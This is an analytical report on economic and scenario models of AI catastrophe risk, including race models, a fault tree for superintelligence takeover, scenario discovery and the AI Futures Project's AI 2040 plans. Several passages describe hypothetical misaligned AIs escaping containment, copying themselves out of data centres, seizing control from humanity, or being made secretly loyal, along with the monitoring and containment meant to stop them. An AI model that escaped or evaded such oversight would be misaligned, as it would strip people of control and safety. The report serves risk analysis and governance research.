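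In this model, slower adoption limits how many sectors get stuck but doesn't make the disaster less likely, so no adoption policy could bring its probability from 20% down to 2%. A safety target would have to limit the damage instead. For example, if no more than 4% of sectors had switched to the technology when the disaster came, about 2% of the economy would be stuck. Such a target works for harms such as disinformation or cyberattacks, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to switch back. The model also covers only the use of a technology, so it can't represent an AI system that escapes during training.

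### Rivals who cut corners

All three models have a single decision-maker for society, except that Acemoglu and Lensman's also includes private firms. In a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that fear of falling behind can drive states to build dangerous technology no matter how rich they are, in which case greater wealth would not lead to greater safety.

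*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and *w*, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus precautions wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *w* is large, skill matters much more than taking fewer precautions. The teams also have a level of enmity *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

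Take three teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own. If one team lowers its precautions by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *w*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But in the third of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a higher risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*s = w / (e × n)*

or at full precautions, if the formula gives more than 1. With *w* at 2 and *e* at 1, each team chooses precautions of 2/3, and the risk of disaster is a third. With two teams, the formula gives full precautions and no risk.

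| Chance of disaster when *w* is 2 | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams usually race more dangerously when they know more about their own or each other's skill. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When everyone's skill is public, a leader with a close rival does the same to stay ahead. If enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, it takes only 0.3 of full precautions and runs a 70% risk of disaster. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. And when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer,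 because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

Three teams that know nothing about skill would meet a 2% target if *w* were at least 2.94 times enmity, *e*. If *w* were 2, enmity could be no higher than 0.68. Governments can't do much about *w*, which depends on the technology, but they can try to build trust between the teams or persuade them to merge. A merger would create another danger by concentrating power.

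AI companies now publish how well their models do on tests, so the real race is probably closest to the last column. The result concerns information about who is ahead, so it doesn't imply that companies should keep everything secret. An agreement to slow down might depend on companies publishing their safety measures, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can undermine trust. The model leaves out anything a team might learn from an earlier accident, because the race is run once and the first AI determines the outcome.

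### Six conditions for one kind of catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use for nuclear power plants. It starts with the disaster at the top and branches down into the events that would have to combine to cause it. Their disaster is a superintelligent AI that seizes control from humanity and causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions all have to hold:

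- An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
- People build an AI that is able to start this process.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

The probability of the catastrophe is the product of the six probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. If all six were 80%, the product would be 26%, and reducing one of them to about 6% would meet a 2% target. The tree shows which condition each safeguard is meant to act on. For instance, restrictions built into the AI act on containment, and research on safe goals acts on the fourth condition. A growth model combines all of this in one exponent for the effect of safety spending.

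Barrett and Baum treat each condition as true or false and leave the probabilities blank, because many are highly uncertain and estimating them properly would take much more research. There are no past cases to base them on. The conditions also depend on one another. Suppose two safeguards, containment and safe goals, both fail in every rushed project and in no others, and one project in ten is rushed. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time, and so do both together, but treating them as independent would give a 1% chance that both fail.

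The tree also covers only one route to disaster and leaves out deliberate misuse of AI. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligent AI isn't a catastrophe in itself. If the safety target is to keep humans in control, it is missed as soon as containment fails. The top of the tree doesn't include the pace of development either. To add it, a modeller would have to estimate how each probability changes when developers have less time.

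### Numbers without data

Critics object that the equations are chosen because they are easy to solve, and that the numbers in them have almost no basis. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, which examines an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's model, calls the model's hazard function a "vast simplification" and its conclusions "not very robust". The sources of the numbers mostly support the critics.

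| Model | Assumption | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Hazard rate of about 0.1% a year today | An often-cited 2007 figure |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Hazard rate starts to fall in about 25 years | Chosen partly to make the graph clear |
| Jones | Extinction risk of 1% or 2% a year | "Completely made up", in his words |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | 20% chance that a disaster is coming | Twice the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk |
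| Armstrong and colleagues | Every skill level equally likely | Assumed |
| Barrett and Baum | No probabilities | – |

Defenders can reply that the models are meant to show which numbers matter. Jones's model does this well. Changing γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk from 33% to 4%, and if γ is 1, changing the yearly risk from 1% to 2% cuts the ideal use of AI from 40 years to none. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the sacrifice needed to meet the 2% target depends much more on today's hazard rate than on the exact effect of safety spending. Raising β from 2 to 4 would reduce the sacrifice from 9% of consumption to about 5%, while a tenfold higher hazard rate would raise it to 71%.

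This reply works only if the equation has roughly the right form. Varying β cannot show that safety might depend on calendar time, because the equation has no term for it, yet adding that dependence can reverse the conclusion about speed. Criticizing the equation's form can therefore be more useful than criticizing its parameter values. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model attributed to consumption risks that technology plausibly causes. The 2024 version makes the hazard rate depend directly on technology.

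The models can therefore support claims such as "if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace, and safeguards are weak, slowing down helps", but not a claim that a particular AI policy keeps the risk below 2%. A scenario framework could use several of the equations side by side, as climate researchers use six models, and give more weight to conclusions that hold across equations. Developers could also record incidents like the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and check whether they become more common when training and releases speed up. Such incidents are far less severe than catastrophes, but the data would give a first rough idea of *z*.

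Work on these models has continued with Jones's paper on safety spending, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revision, and Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which connects scenarios of existential risk with economic growth. But *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, still calls for frameworks that connect AI capabilities to their effects on cybersecurity and society. The agenda draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. These frameworks are not among its ten most important priorities, which include a tamper-proof hardware module to protect AI models from theft. The module may well be worth building, but without a model that connects capabilities to harm, it is hard to say how much risk it would remove.

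## Finding the conditions for safety in large sets of model runs

A model may still be useful when nobody can defend its input values, if someone runs it thousands of times with different ones. A researcher can then look for what the runs that meet the safety target have in common, such as slow progress or friendly rivals, and state it as a condition. Robert Lempert, David Groves, Benjamin Bryant and others at RAND developed this approach and have used it mainly for decisions about water, energy and climate.

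### Stress tests instead of predictions

In the early 1980s, RAND analysts disagreed about whether computer simulations of combat were useful. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British fleet needed about two months to get there, and everyone knew which forces would fight. The sceptics challenged their colleagues to predict the outcome. The colleagues declined, saying the simulations were for insight, and the sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

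Lempert thinks the sceptics applied the wrong test, because a model that can't predict the war can still help the British decide which forces to send and how to use them. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) still argues that searching for predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, on problems like climate change.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RAND's procedure, called *robust decision making*. Analysts use the model to run a proposed plan through a very large number of possible futures, rather than to describe a best-guess future, and look for those in which the plan fails. Then they change the plan and run it again. People who disagree about which future is likely can still agree that a plan fails in too many of them.

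In an early application, Lempert and a colleague asked whether governments should subsidise clean technology in addition to taxing carbon. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs, including how fast costs fall and how companies learn about new equipment from each other. They kept only input settings that reproduced fifty years of economic growth and energy use, then used an algorithm to pick as varied a set as possible, which gave 1,611 futures. Combining the tax with the subsidy was the robust choice under two definitions of "robust".

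Different definitions can also lead to different policy choices. In the first section's table, testing AI models before release gave a risk of 4% among cooperating states and 6% among rivals, while a cap on computing power gave 1% and 9%. The second row below uses regret, which is how much riskier a policy is than the safest one in the same world.

| Rule | Tests before release | Cap with inspectors | Choice |
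|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk in the worst world | 6% | 9% | Tests |
| Smallest regret in the worst world | 3 points | 3 points | Tie |
| Meets the 2% target in the most worlds | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Cap |

RAND's analysts commonly use some version of the last rule, which suits a fixed safety target. But the rule ignores the size of a failure, so it counts the cap's 9% among rivals the same as a near miss of 2.1%.

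### Peeling away the failures

*Scenario discovery* is the step that identifies a condition from many model runs. Bryant's *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* describes it as using algorithms to find sets of plausible future conditions that may lead to unacceptable results. The same search can find the conditions for acceptable results.

An invented model has two uncertain inputs. One is takeoff duration, the time between AI that can automate AI research and AI far beyond human ability. The other is how long researchers need to make such AI safe. Each can be 6, 12, 24, 48 or 72 months, which gives 25 runs. A run meets the target if takeoff lasts at least as long as the safety work, and 15 of the 25 do.

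| Takeoff duration | Safety work needs 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 72 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 12 months | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 24 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 48 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 72 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The usual algorithm is PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method. It starts with a box that contains every run. At each step, it tries cutting a thin slice off each side of the box, such as the runs with the shortest takeoff, and makes the cut that most increases the share of successes among the remaining runs. In TMIP-EMAT, a toolkit for transport planners, the analyst sets how thick the slices are.

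Each box has a *density*, the share of its runs that succeed, and a *coverage*, the share of all successful runs that lie in it. The table shows how PRIM proceeds in the example.

| Box | Runs | Successes | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 25 | 15 | 60% | 100% |
| Takeoff at least 12 months | 20 | 14 | 70% | 93% |
| Takeoff at least 12 months, safety work at most 48 | 16 | 13 | 81% | 87% |
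| Takeoff at least 24 months, safety work at most 48 | 12 | 11 | 92% | 73% |
| Takeoff at least 24 months, safety work at most 24 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 60% |

The first cut could equally have removed the runs in which safety work needs 72 months, but the search ends at the same box either way.

An analyst might prefer a condition with only one part, "takeoff lasts at least 24 months". That box contains 15 runs, of which 12 succeed, so its density is 80%. It contains 12 of the 15 successes in the full set, so its coverage is also 80%. Adding "safety work needs at most 24 months" removes the three failures and three of the successes, which raises density to 100% and lowers coverage to 60%.

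A government relying on a condition should care most about density, because a failure inside the box could be catastrophic. Coverage matters to someone deciding whether to give up. A country facing a 12-month takeoff is outside the 100% box, but it still meets the target if safety work needs no more than 12 months. Meeting the box's conditions is enough for success in the model, but there may be other routes.

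### When a box is the wrong shape

The true boundary in the example runs diagonally across the grid, so no box can follow it. After setting aside the nine runs in the best box, an analyst could add a box in which both times are at most 12 months and another in which both are at least 48. The three boxes together contain all 15 successes and only two failures, but the resulting rule, "takeoff long and safety work short, or both short, or both long", is awkward to present to a minister. If the analyst adds the ratio of the two times as an extra input, a single threshold on that ratio separates every success from every failure. The analyst must first suspect that the ratio matters, which is easy here but much harder with thirty inputs. Some algorithms can cut diagonally, but they don't reliably do better than PRIM.

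Boxes also become hard to use when there are many inputs. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats an analysis by Bryant and Lempert of 882 runs, 89 of which had the outcome of interest. The first box contains 45 runs, all of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage 51%. But it restricts six inputs, and a condition with six parts is hard to remember and hard for a government to bring about. An analyst can drop some restrictions and accept a lower density.

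A perfect score on 45 runs may also be luck. If the true failure rate in that region were 5%, a random sample of 45 runs would still contain no failures about one time in ten. The search makes a lucky score more likely because it picks the boxes that happened to look best. When the model is fast, the analyst can draw new runs inside the box and count the failures. About 150 new runs without a failure would be fairly good evidence that fewer than 2% fail. Repeating the whole search on a fresh sample shows whether the box stays in roughly the same place.

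### Searching with more than one policy

RAND's stress tests usually start from a particular plan and look for the worlds where it fails. To find the worlds where a target is reachable, an analyst has to run every allowed policy in every world and count a world as a success if at least one policy meets the target. Testing ten policies in a thousand worlds therefore takes ten thousand runs.

Suppose the government in the 25-run example can pause AI development for up to 24 months during takeoff, while safety work continues at full speed. The target is then reachable in 20 of the 25 worlds. The condition "safety work needs at most 48 months" now has a density and coverage of 90%, even though it doesn't mention takeoff. The length of takeoff matters less because the government can partly choose it, and the difficulty of the safety work becomes the main concern. This result assumes that safety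 work continues during the pause. If researchers can learn only from newer and more capable systems, a pause delays safety work as much as AI development and doesn't help.

### Why a share of runs is not a probability

A result of "60% of runs succeed" does not mean a 60% chance of success, because the percentage depends on which values the analyst put in the grid. Adding takeoff durations of 96 and 120 months raises the success rate to 71% (25 of 35 runs) and the density of the box "takeoff at least 24 months" from 80% to 88%.

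To get a probability of success, a forecaster has to estimate how likely each world is. If the forecaster gives a 60% chance to a six-month takeoff and 10% to each of the other four durations, and considers all five safety times equally likely, the chance of success is 40%. The forecaster also has to decide whether the inputs are correlated. AI that automates research quickly might also speed up safety work, which would make a short takeoff with a short safety time more common than an even grid implies.

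The boundary doesn't depend on these weights. A world where takeoff takes 12 months and safety work takes 24 fails however likely anyone thinks it is. RAND's analysts therefore often ask how likely a group of worlds would have to be for one plan to beat another. The first section gave an answer of this kind when it showed that the chance of cooperation must be above one half for a cap to have a lower average risk than testing. People who can't agree on the probability may still agree on whether it is above one half.

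Climate researchers face the same temptation with much larger collections of scenarios. *Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights* (Guivarch, Le Gallic and colleagues, 2022) warns that even a large ensemble doesn't explore the possibilities fully or evenly. Its medians and ranges reflect only the options that modellers chose to study, and treating it as a distribution assumes that every scenario is equally likely. The paper distinguishes structured ensembles, in which researchers vary the inputs or the models by design, from unstructured ones, which they gather from various sources. The 25 runs are structured, so a reader can at least see where the 60% came from. This is much harder with the IPCC's scenario database, which is unstructured.

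### What is in the IPCC's database

The IPCC assessed more than 2,000 global scenarios for its sixth report on cutting emissions. *Spread in climate policy scenarios unravelled* counts 1,202 that passed a check against historical data and included an estimate of the resulting warming. They come from only 13 model families. *Scenarios in IPCC assessments* (Pirani, Fuglestvedt and colleagues, 2024) notes that most of the scenarios use SSP2, the middle-of-the-road society. Worlds of rivalry or deep inequality, which may matter more for testing a target, get much less attention.

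Modelling groups submit scenarios voluntarily, and some submit many more than others. *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations*, from the Oslo climate research institute CICERO, reports that more than 50 models contributed, but four of them produced two thirds of the scenarios. About half came from a single study.

This affects figures that governments quote. In the median scenario for 1.5°C, greenhouse gas emissions fall by 43% between 2019 and 2030, a figure included in the plan agreed at the 2022 climate summit in Sharm el-Sheikh. But 42% of the 1.5°C scenarios come from one model, REMIND, in which emissions fall more slowly at first than in the others. Without REMIND, the median cut is 50%. Leaving out the largest study moves the median date for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from 2098 to 2084, because many of that study's scenarios, by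 design, don't reach net zero this century.

Sognnaes and Peters (2025), in *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings*, the source of these figures, conclude that weighting by model or by study, such as counting each model once, is not a straightforward solution. One difficulty is that models with different names may share most of their assumptions, while a single model can produce very different results when applied to different questions. *AR6 scenarios database* (2023) argues more broadly that the way the IPCC curates its scenarios favours particular models and that the results may have limited statistical meaning.

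Missing runs can distort the results as much as repeated ones. Guivarch and colleagues report that in some collections, only the most optimistic models had pathways that met the strictest limits. In an invented example, a loose limit costs 1% of GDP in one model and a strict limit costs 2%. In a second model, the loose limit costs 4% and the strict one can't be met at all. The average cost is 2.5% for the loose limit and 2% for the strict one, so the strict limit looks cheaper. Researchers have used regression to correct for this, in effect estimating the missing results.

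A collection of models of AI development would probably have the same problem. If only the optimistic models could bring the risk below 0.1%, safety at that level would look cheap in every run that achieved it.

Analysts have good reasons to remove scenarios with errors or implausible trends from a database, but Guivarch and colleagues point out that they may also remove improbable, high-risk futures and sudden breaks with the past. A safety target for AI is meant to cover such futures too.

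### How climate researchers compare models

Of the IPCC's 1,336 scenarios, 937 come from model comparisons, according to *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* (Fujimori, Krey and colleagues, 2025). In a model comparison, several groups run the same scenarios under the same protocol. The organisers choose a question and specify which scenarios to run and which variables to report. Each group runs its own model and sends in the results. The organisers assess the data and publish it after the paper appears.

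A finding is more credible when models with different equations produce it, and a comparison doesn't need a huge number of models to show this. The major comparisons that Fujimori and colleagues list, going back to 1993, each included between 3 and 19 models.

Fujimori and colleagues are concerned about who takes part in model comparisons. The European Union has funded most of the recent ones, and a group normally has to belong to the funded consortium to join. Models from the same few institutions can agree because their builders share a view of the world. Fujimori and colleagues propose that a central organisation endorse each comparison, that the organisers publish the protocol for comment before anyone runs it, and that any group with a suitable model be able to submit results. They admit that this would take more staff and money than the field has now, particularly for checking data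 from less experienced groups.

### What exists for AI

AI forecasters already vary the inputs of a single model, as in the AI Futures Project's runs with Eli Lifland's settings. Lifland chose the inputs to express his beliefs, so the 38% chance of an explosion in AI progress is his own probability estimate. All the runs use the same equations, so running more of them can't show whether those equations are right.

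METR's eight-parameter model was partly a response to this larger one, so the two can be roughly compared. But the teams didn't follow a shared protocol, and the models estimate dates for different milestones. Neither model calculates harm, so their runs can't be checked against a safety target.

Expert panels have supplied judgements where there is no model, as in the UK's scenarios and the 2022 forecasting tournament. These exercises produced a few narratives and some probabilities, which is too little for an algorithm to search.

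Language models could make expert panels much cheaper. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to simulate five experts discussing Germany's energy transition. The simulated panel agreed on 15 drivers with three states each, giving about 14 million combinations. It then scored how the drivers affect each other, as in cross-impact balance. A program varied these scores at random, with larger changes where the panel was less confident, and followed each run in five-year steps to 2050.

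Ross and Ross suggest that the method would work in other fields, and they keep the full transcripts, more than 250,000 words, so that anyone can check how the panel reached a score. But all five experts are the same language model, so their agreement is no more independent than agreement among a thousand scenarios from REMIND. A panel on AI risk would also have a conflict of interest, because the company behind the model has a stake in the answer.

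Researchers could try scenario discovery on AI risk without building a new model. The race equation from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, for example, gives the chance of disaster from *w* (how much skill matters), the enmity between teams and the number of teams. Suppose nobody knows any team's skill, *w* is 1, 2, 3 or 4, enmity is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and there are two to five teams. Of the 64 combinations, 41 meet a 2% target.

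| Condition | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *w* at least 3 | 88% | 68% |
| Enmity at most 0.5 | 84% | 66% |
| *w* at least 3 and enmity at most 0.75 | 96% | 56% |
| *w* at least 2 and enmity at most 0.5 | 96% | 56% |

The last two boxes have the same scores, so an algorithm would rank them equally. The last condition is more useful to a government, which has a better chance of reducing enmity than of changing *w*. The exercise is weak evidence about the real world, because the ranges are invented and the equation leaves out almost everything about AI except the race.

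### What a real AI ensemble would need

Going by what has worked and gone wrong in climate research, a useful ensemble for AI safety would need at least the following:

- A target that every group applies in the same way, such as at most a 2% chance of catastrophe over twenty years, with one definition of catastrophe.
- Models that calculate a risk from capabilities, safeguards and the behaviour of rivals, instead of fixing the level of safety in advance.
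- Several groups that don't share staff or equations. Three would be a start.
- A common set of worlds, with the same growth in compute and the same political conditions, and a common list of policies that each group runs in every world.
- Wide ranges for the inputs, including values that most experts consider unlikely. A full grid with five values for each of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model would take about 10^23 runs, so researchers would have to draw a sample.
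- A record of every run that missed the target, with the reason. Otherwise the optimistic models will dominate the results for strict targets.
- Checks on quality. Climate modellers compare each scenario with historical data, ask whether its first few years are feasible given what is already under construction, and make sure that the parts add up to the totals. An AI model that starts in 2023 should roughly reproduce the growth in compute and time horizons since then, and shouldn't use data centres in 2027 that nobody has begun to build.
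- Public inputs and outputs, so that an outsider can remove one model and see whether the conditions change.

Most of this takes money and organisation. The hard part is the risk models, which lack data that a shared protocol won't supply. Several groups could all leave out the same danger, so their results could agree and still miss it.

Comparing a few crude models would be better than making one of them more elaborate. Analysts should search each model's runs separately before combining them, so that a model with ten thousand runs doesn't outweigh one with two hundred. If they found the condition "safety work needs at most 24 months" in the runs of three models with different equations, a government would have some reason to fund efforts to shorten that work. If they found it in only one model's runs, they should first examine that model's equations.

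## Scenarios that start from a safe outcome and work out what it requires

Even if several models implied that safety depends on a slow takeoff, a government trying to bring one about would still have to decide what to propose, to whom and in what order, and guess how its rivals would respond. Backcasting is one way to work this out. The most detailed attempt for AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 story in which governments hold back superintelligence until researchers are highly confident that it will be safe.

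### Writing out how a policy would succeed

The AI Futures Project calls its method *scenario scrutiny*. A policy's author writes a plausible future in which the policy makes the world better, asking after each event what happens next and whether anyone could do better by acting differently. Unlike scenario planning, which explores many futures, scenario scrutiny is used to test and improve a single plan.

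One example takes the world of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier story, and adds a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research 50-fold. OpenBrain doesn't know whether Agent-4 is aligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but it gives up its lead if it shuts the system down. The liability law may have prevented some risky products earlier, but it doesn't resolve this dilemma.

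The law's supporters can answer that they had a different future in mind, such as one where criminals misuse AI and courts can still award damages. The group accepts this answer, and the two sides can then argue about which future is more plausible. That question is easier to discuss than whether liability is a good idea in general.

Other proposals run into problems sooner. Retraining programmes assume that displaced workers can move to jobs that AI can't do, but a general AI may learn those jobs too. Plans to "beat China" usually don't cover what happens after the victory. The writer Gwern asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead. His options include sabotaging China's AI projects, licensing the technology to China, and enjoying the economic growth until China catches up.

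The method has drawbacks, which the group mostly admits. Readers can't tell from a story which details the author is sure of or which ones the plan depends on. Writing a story can also make its author more confident without improving the plan. A commenter adds that leaders sometimes act on pride or whim, so a story in which every country follows its interests may be less realistic than it looks. The group replies that an author may include such behaviour but should give a reason for it.

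### A forecast and a recommendation

*AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 forecast, places the main milestones within months of each other in 2027, from an AI that codes better than the best human programmers to superintelligence. The group now summarizes its prediction as either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese consultant's summary of the group's work, the group judged in August 2026 that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

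*AI 2040* describes what the AI Futures Project thinks should happen, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, AI would fully automate AI research in 2030 without intervention, and superintelligence would follow soon after. Instead, governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the adoption of Plan A as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that it assumes the United States makes good decisions, but every other country has to behave believably and may try to cheat. In the notation used earlier, American policy is *p* and everyone else's behaviour belongs to *x*. The scenario therefore needs a reason for China to accept the deal. The reason given is that China is behind, so a tie that both sides can enforce is better for it than losing. China also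 shares the American worries about job losses, unrest and AI that nobody controls.

### Plan A's chain of conditions

The right-hand column of the table lists what seems to have to hold for each step to work.

| Year in the story | What happens | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the US presidential election | Voters already see large effects |
| 2029 | The US and China make a deal, owners declare their chips, and all new training pauses | Both sides prefer a tie to a race, and inspectors can find nearly all the chips |
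| 2030 | Research restarts in the open | Companies give up their secrets, and nobody can steal the models themselves |
| 2035 | Developers pause once AI matches top human experts in every field | People can contain AI that they don't fully trust |
| 2038–2039 | Alignment becomes a science | Expert-level AIs do honest research on it |
| 2040 | Developers carefully move on to superintelligence | The deal has lasted eleven years, and regulators are right to be confident |

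The deal is about chips because they are hard to hide. Only a few factories make them, and training an advanced model takes huge numbers of them in data centres whose power supply is easy to spot. In 2029, the largest buyers and sellers publish their transactions, and each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. Companies can keep running existing models, but inspectors fit devices that check that nobody is training new ones. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

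In one scenario, almost all AI research is public from 2030. If everyone can see how a company trains its models, competitors and auditors can warn of dangerous methods, and it becomes hard to make the models secretly loyal to the company's owner. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so companies have less to gain from racing in secret.

The authors also want progress to be reversible. Regulators steer developers towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but can't recall a published algorithm. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each host would try to seize the foreign chips and their owner would destroy them, so neither side would gain an advantage. The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction".

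The AIs of 2035 may not be fully aligned, so safety depends mainly on containing them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the data centres have so little network capacity that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers also deliberately build some misaligned AIs, under tight control, to see whether they could escape. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so developers stop at expert level and have the AIs work on alignment.

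The pause has to last long enough for that work but end before the deal does. Alexander worries more about the deal ending too soon. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, three years after its suspension, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He estimates that up to 1.5% of chips would be hidden, and a secret project using them might gain a decisive advantage after a little over a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous system, and inspectors could not find every project after that.

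Nobody knows how long the alignment work would take. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project, says a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone. He thinks a few years could plausibly be enough with help from a billion trustworthy expert-level AIs, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person. The containment step is therefore crucial, because the AIs have to be useful for alignment research before anyone has shown that they are aligned.

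### How much safety each plan might buy

The scenario also includes worse plans. In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI projects and uses the extra time to work on safety. In Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead to work on safety, and a variant called C+ adds American regulation. In Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed and devote at least 1% of their resources to safety. The figures below come from Hamamoto. Eli Lifland estimated the middle two columns, and the last column gives the range across five of the six authors.

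| Plan | Time from an automated coder to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B, sabotage | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+, domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C, spending the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D, race | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

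Friedman cites the same 3–15% for Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20%, perhaps because they also count "something like it". All these figures are personal judgements, not the output of a model. Lifland says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D.

Taken at face value, the figures show how much a political campaign might achieve. Suppose a campaign moves ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. The overall chance of avoiding takeover then rises by

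*0.10 × (72 − 25) = 4.7 points*

Moving ten points from Plan D to C+ adds only 2 points. A campaign for domestic regulation would therefore have to move about 23.5 points to do as much good, which may still be easier than getting a treaty with China. Moving ten points from D to B adds 2.5 points, but this figure counts only takeover risk and omits the main objection to Plan B, that sabotage could start a war. It therefore makes Plan B look better than the authors think it is.

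Differences in takeoff duration don't fully explain Lifland's estimates. Takeoff is only about a month longer under Plan C than under Plan D, yet the estimated chance of avoiding takeover is 15 percentage points higher. Most of that gain presumably comes from more safety work during takeoff. Plan D includes about 200 researcher-years of safety work, while Plan A includes a million.

Friedman reports the authors' estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. Even if people avoid takeover in every case where the deal holds, that accounts for only 52 of Lifland's 72 percentage points. The other 20 must come from cases where the deal fails, so people would have to avoid takeover in at least 42% of those (20 out of 48), well above the 25% for Plan D. Lifland must therefore think that a few years of slowdown help even if the deal later fails.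 He guesses that the risk of failure in the first five years alone is 35–40%, which suggests that the deal is most fragile at the start and that safety work should begin as early as possible.

None of the plans comes close to meeting the 2% limit used as an example throughout this report. Lifland puts Plan A's takeover risk at 28%, fourteen times that limit. The story starts from a good outcome, but if that estimate is roughly right, the plan behind it wouldn't meet any safety target that regulators accept in other industries.

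### How far the authors disagree

Ryan Greenblatt, another coauthor, described a similar set of plans in 2025. Plan A had strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government had a lead of one to three years, and in Plan C, a company had a lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company worked on safety with limited computing power, and in Plan E, almost nobody did. His estimates of takeover risk ranged from 7% for Plan A to 75% for Plan E.

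The 7% is far below the 2026 estimates. According to Hamamoto, the authors' individual figures for Plan A now imply a takeover risk between 19% and 30%. If that range includes Greenblatt's own estimate, his new figure is at least 2.7 times as high as his old one. He may have become more pessimistic, but the two versions of Plan A also differ, and the later one may allow more for mistakes in carrying it out.

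Kokotajlo's figures are also hard to reconcile. He told Rodriguez and Cox that even Plan A has about a 15% risk of total catastrophe, which is below the range for takeover alone. He may have been thinking of a version of the plan that governments carry out well.

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagree most about the worse plans. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding takeover in a race at 10%, and Greenblatt puts it at 55%. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would add 6 to 7 points to the overall chance of avoiding takeover on Kokotajlo's estimates, but only about 1.5 to 2.6 on Greenblatt's. Both can still recommend Plan A because they think it is safer than racing, but campaigning for it is worth much less effort on Greenblatt's estimates.

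### Halting, and building narrower tools

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers an eventual halt to advanced AI development the most credible way to avoid human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, its 2025 research agenda, argues that countries should build an "off switch" before they agree to use it. The off switch is the ability to monitor and evaluate advanced AI development and enforce limits on it. MIRI argues that it would also help against terrorism and conflict between states. People who doubt that AI will escape human control could therefore support building it.

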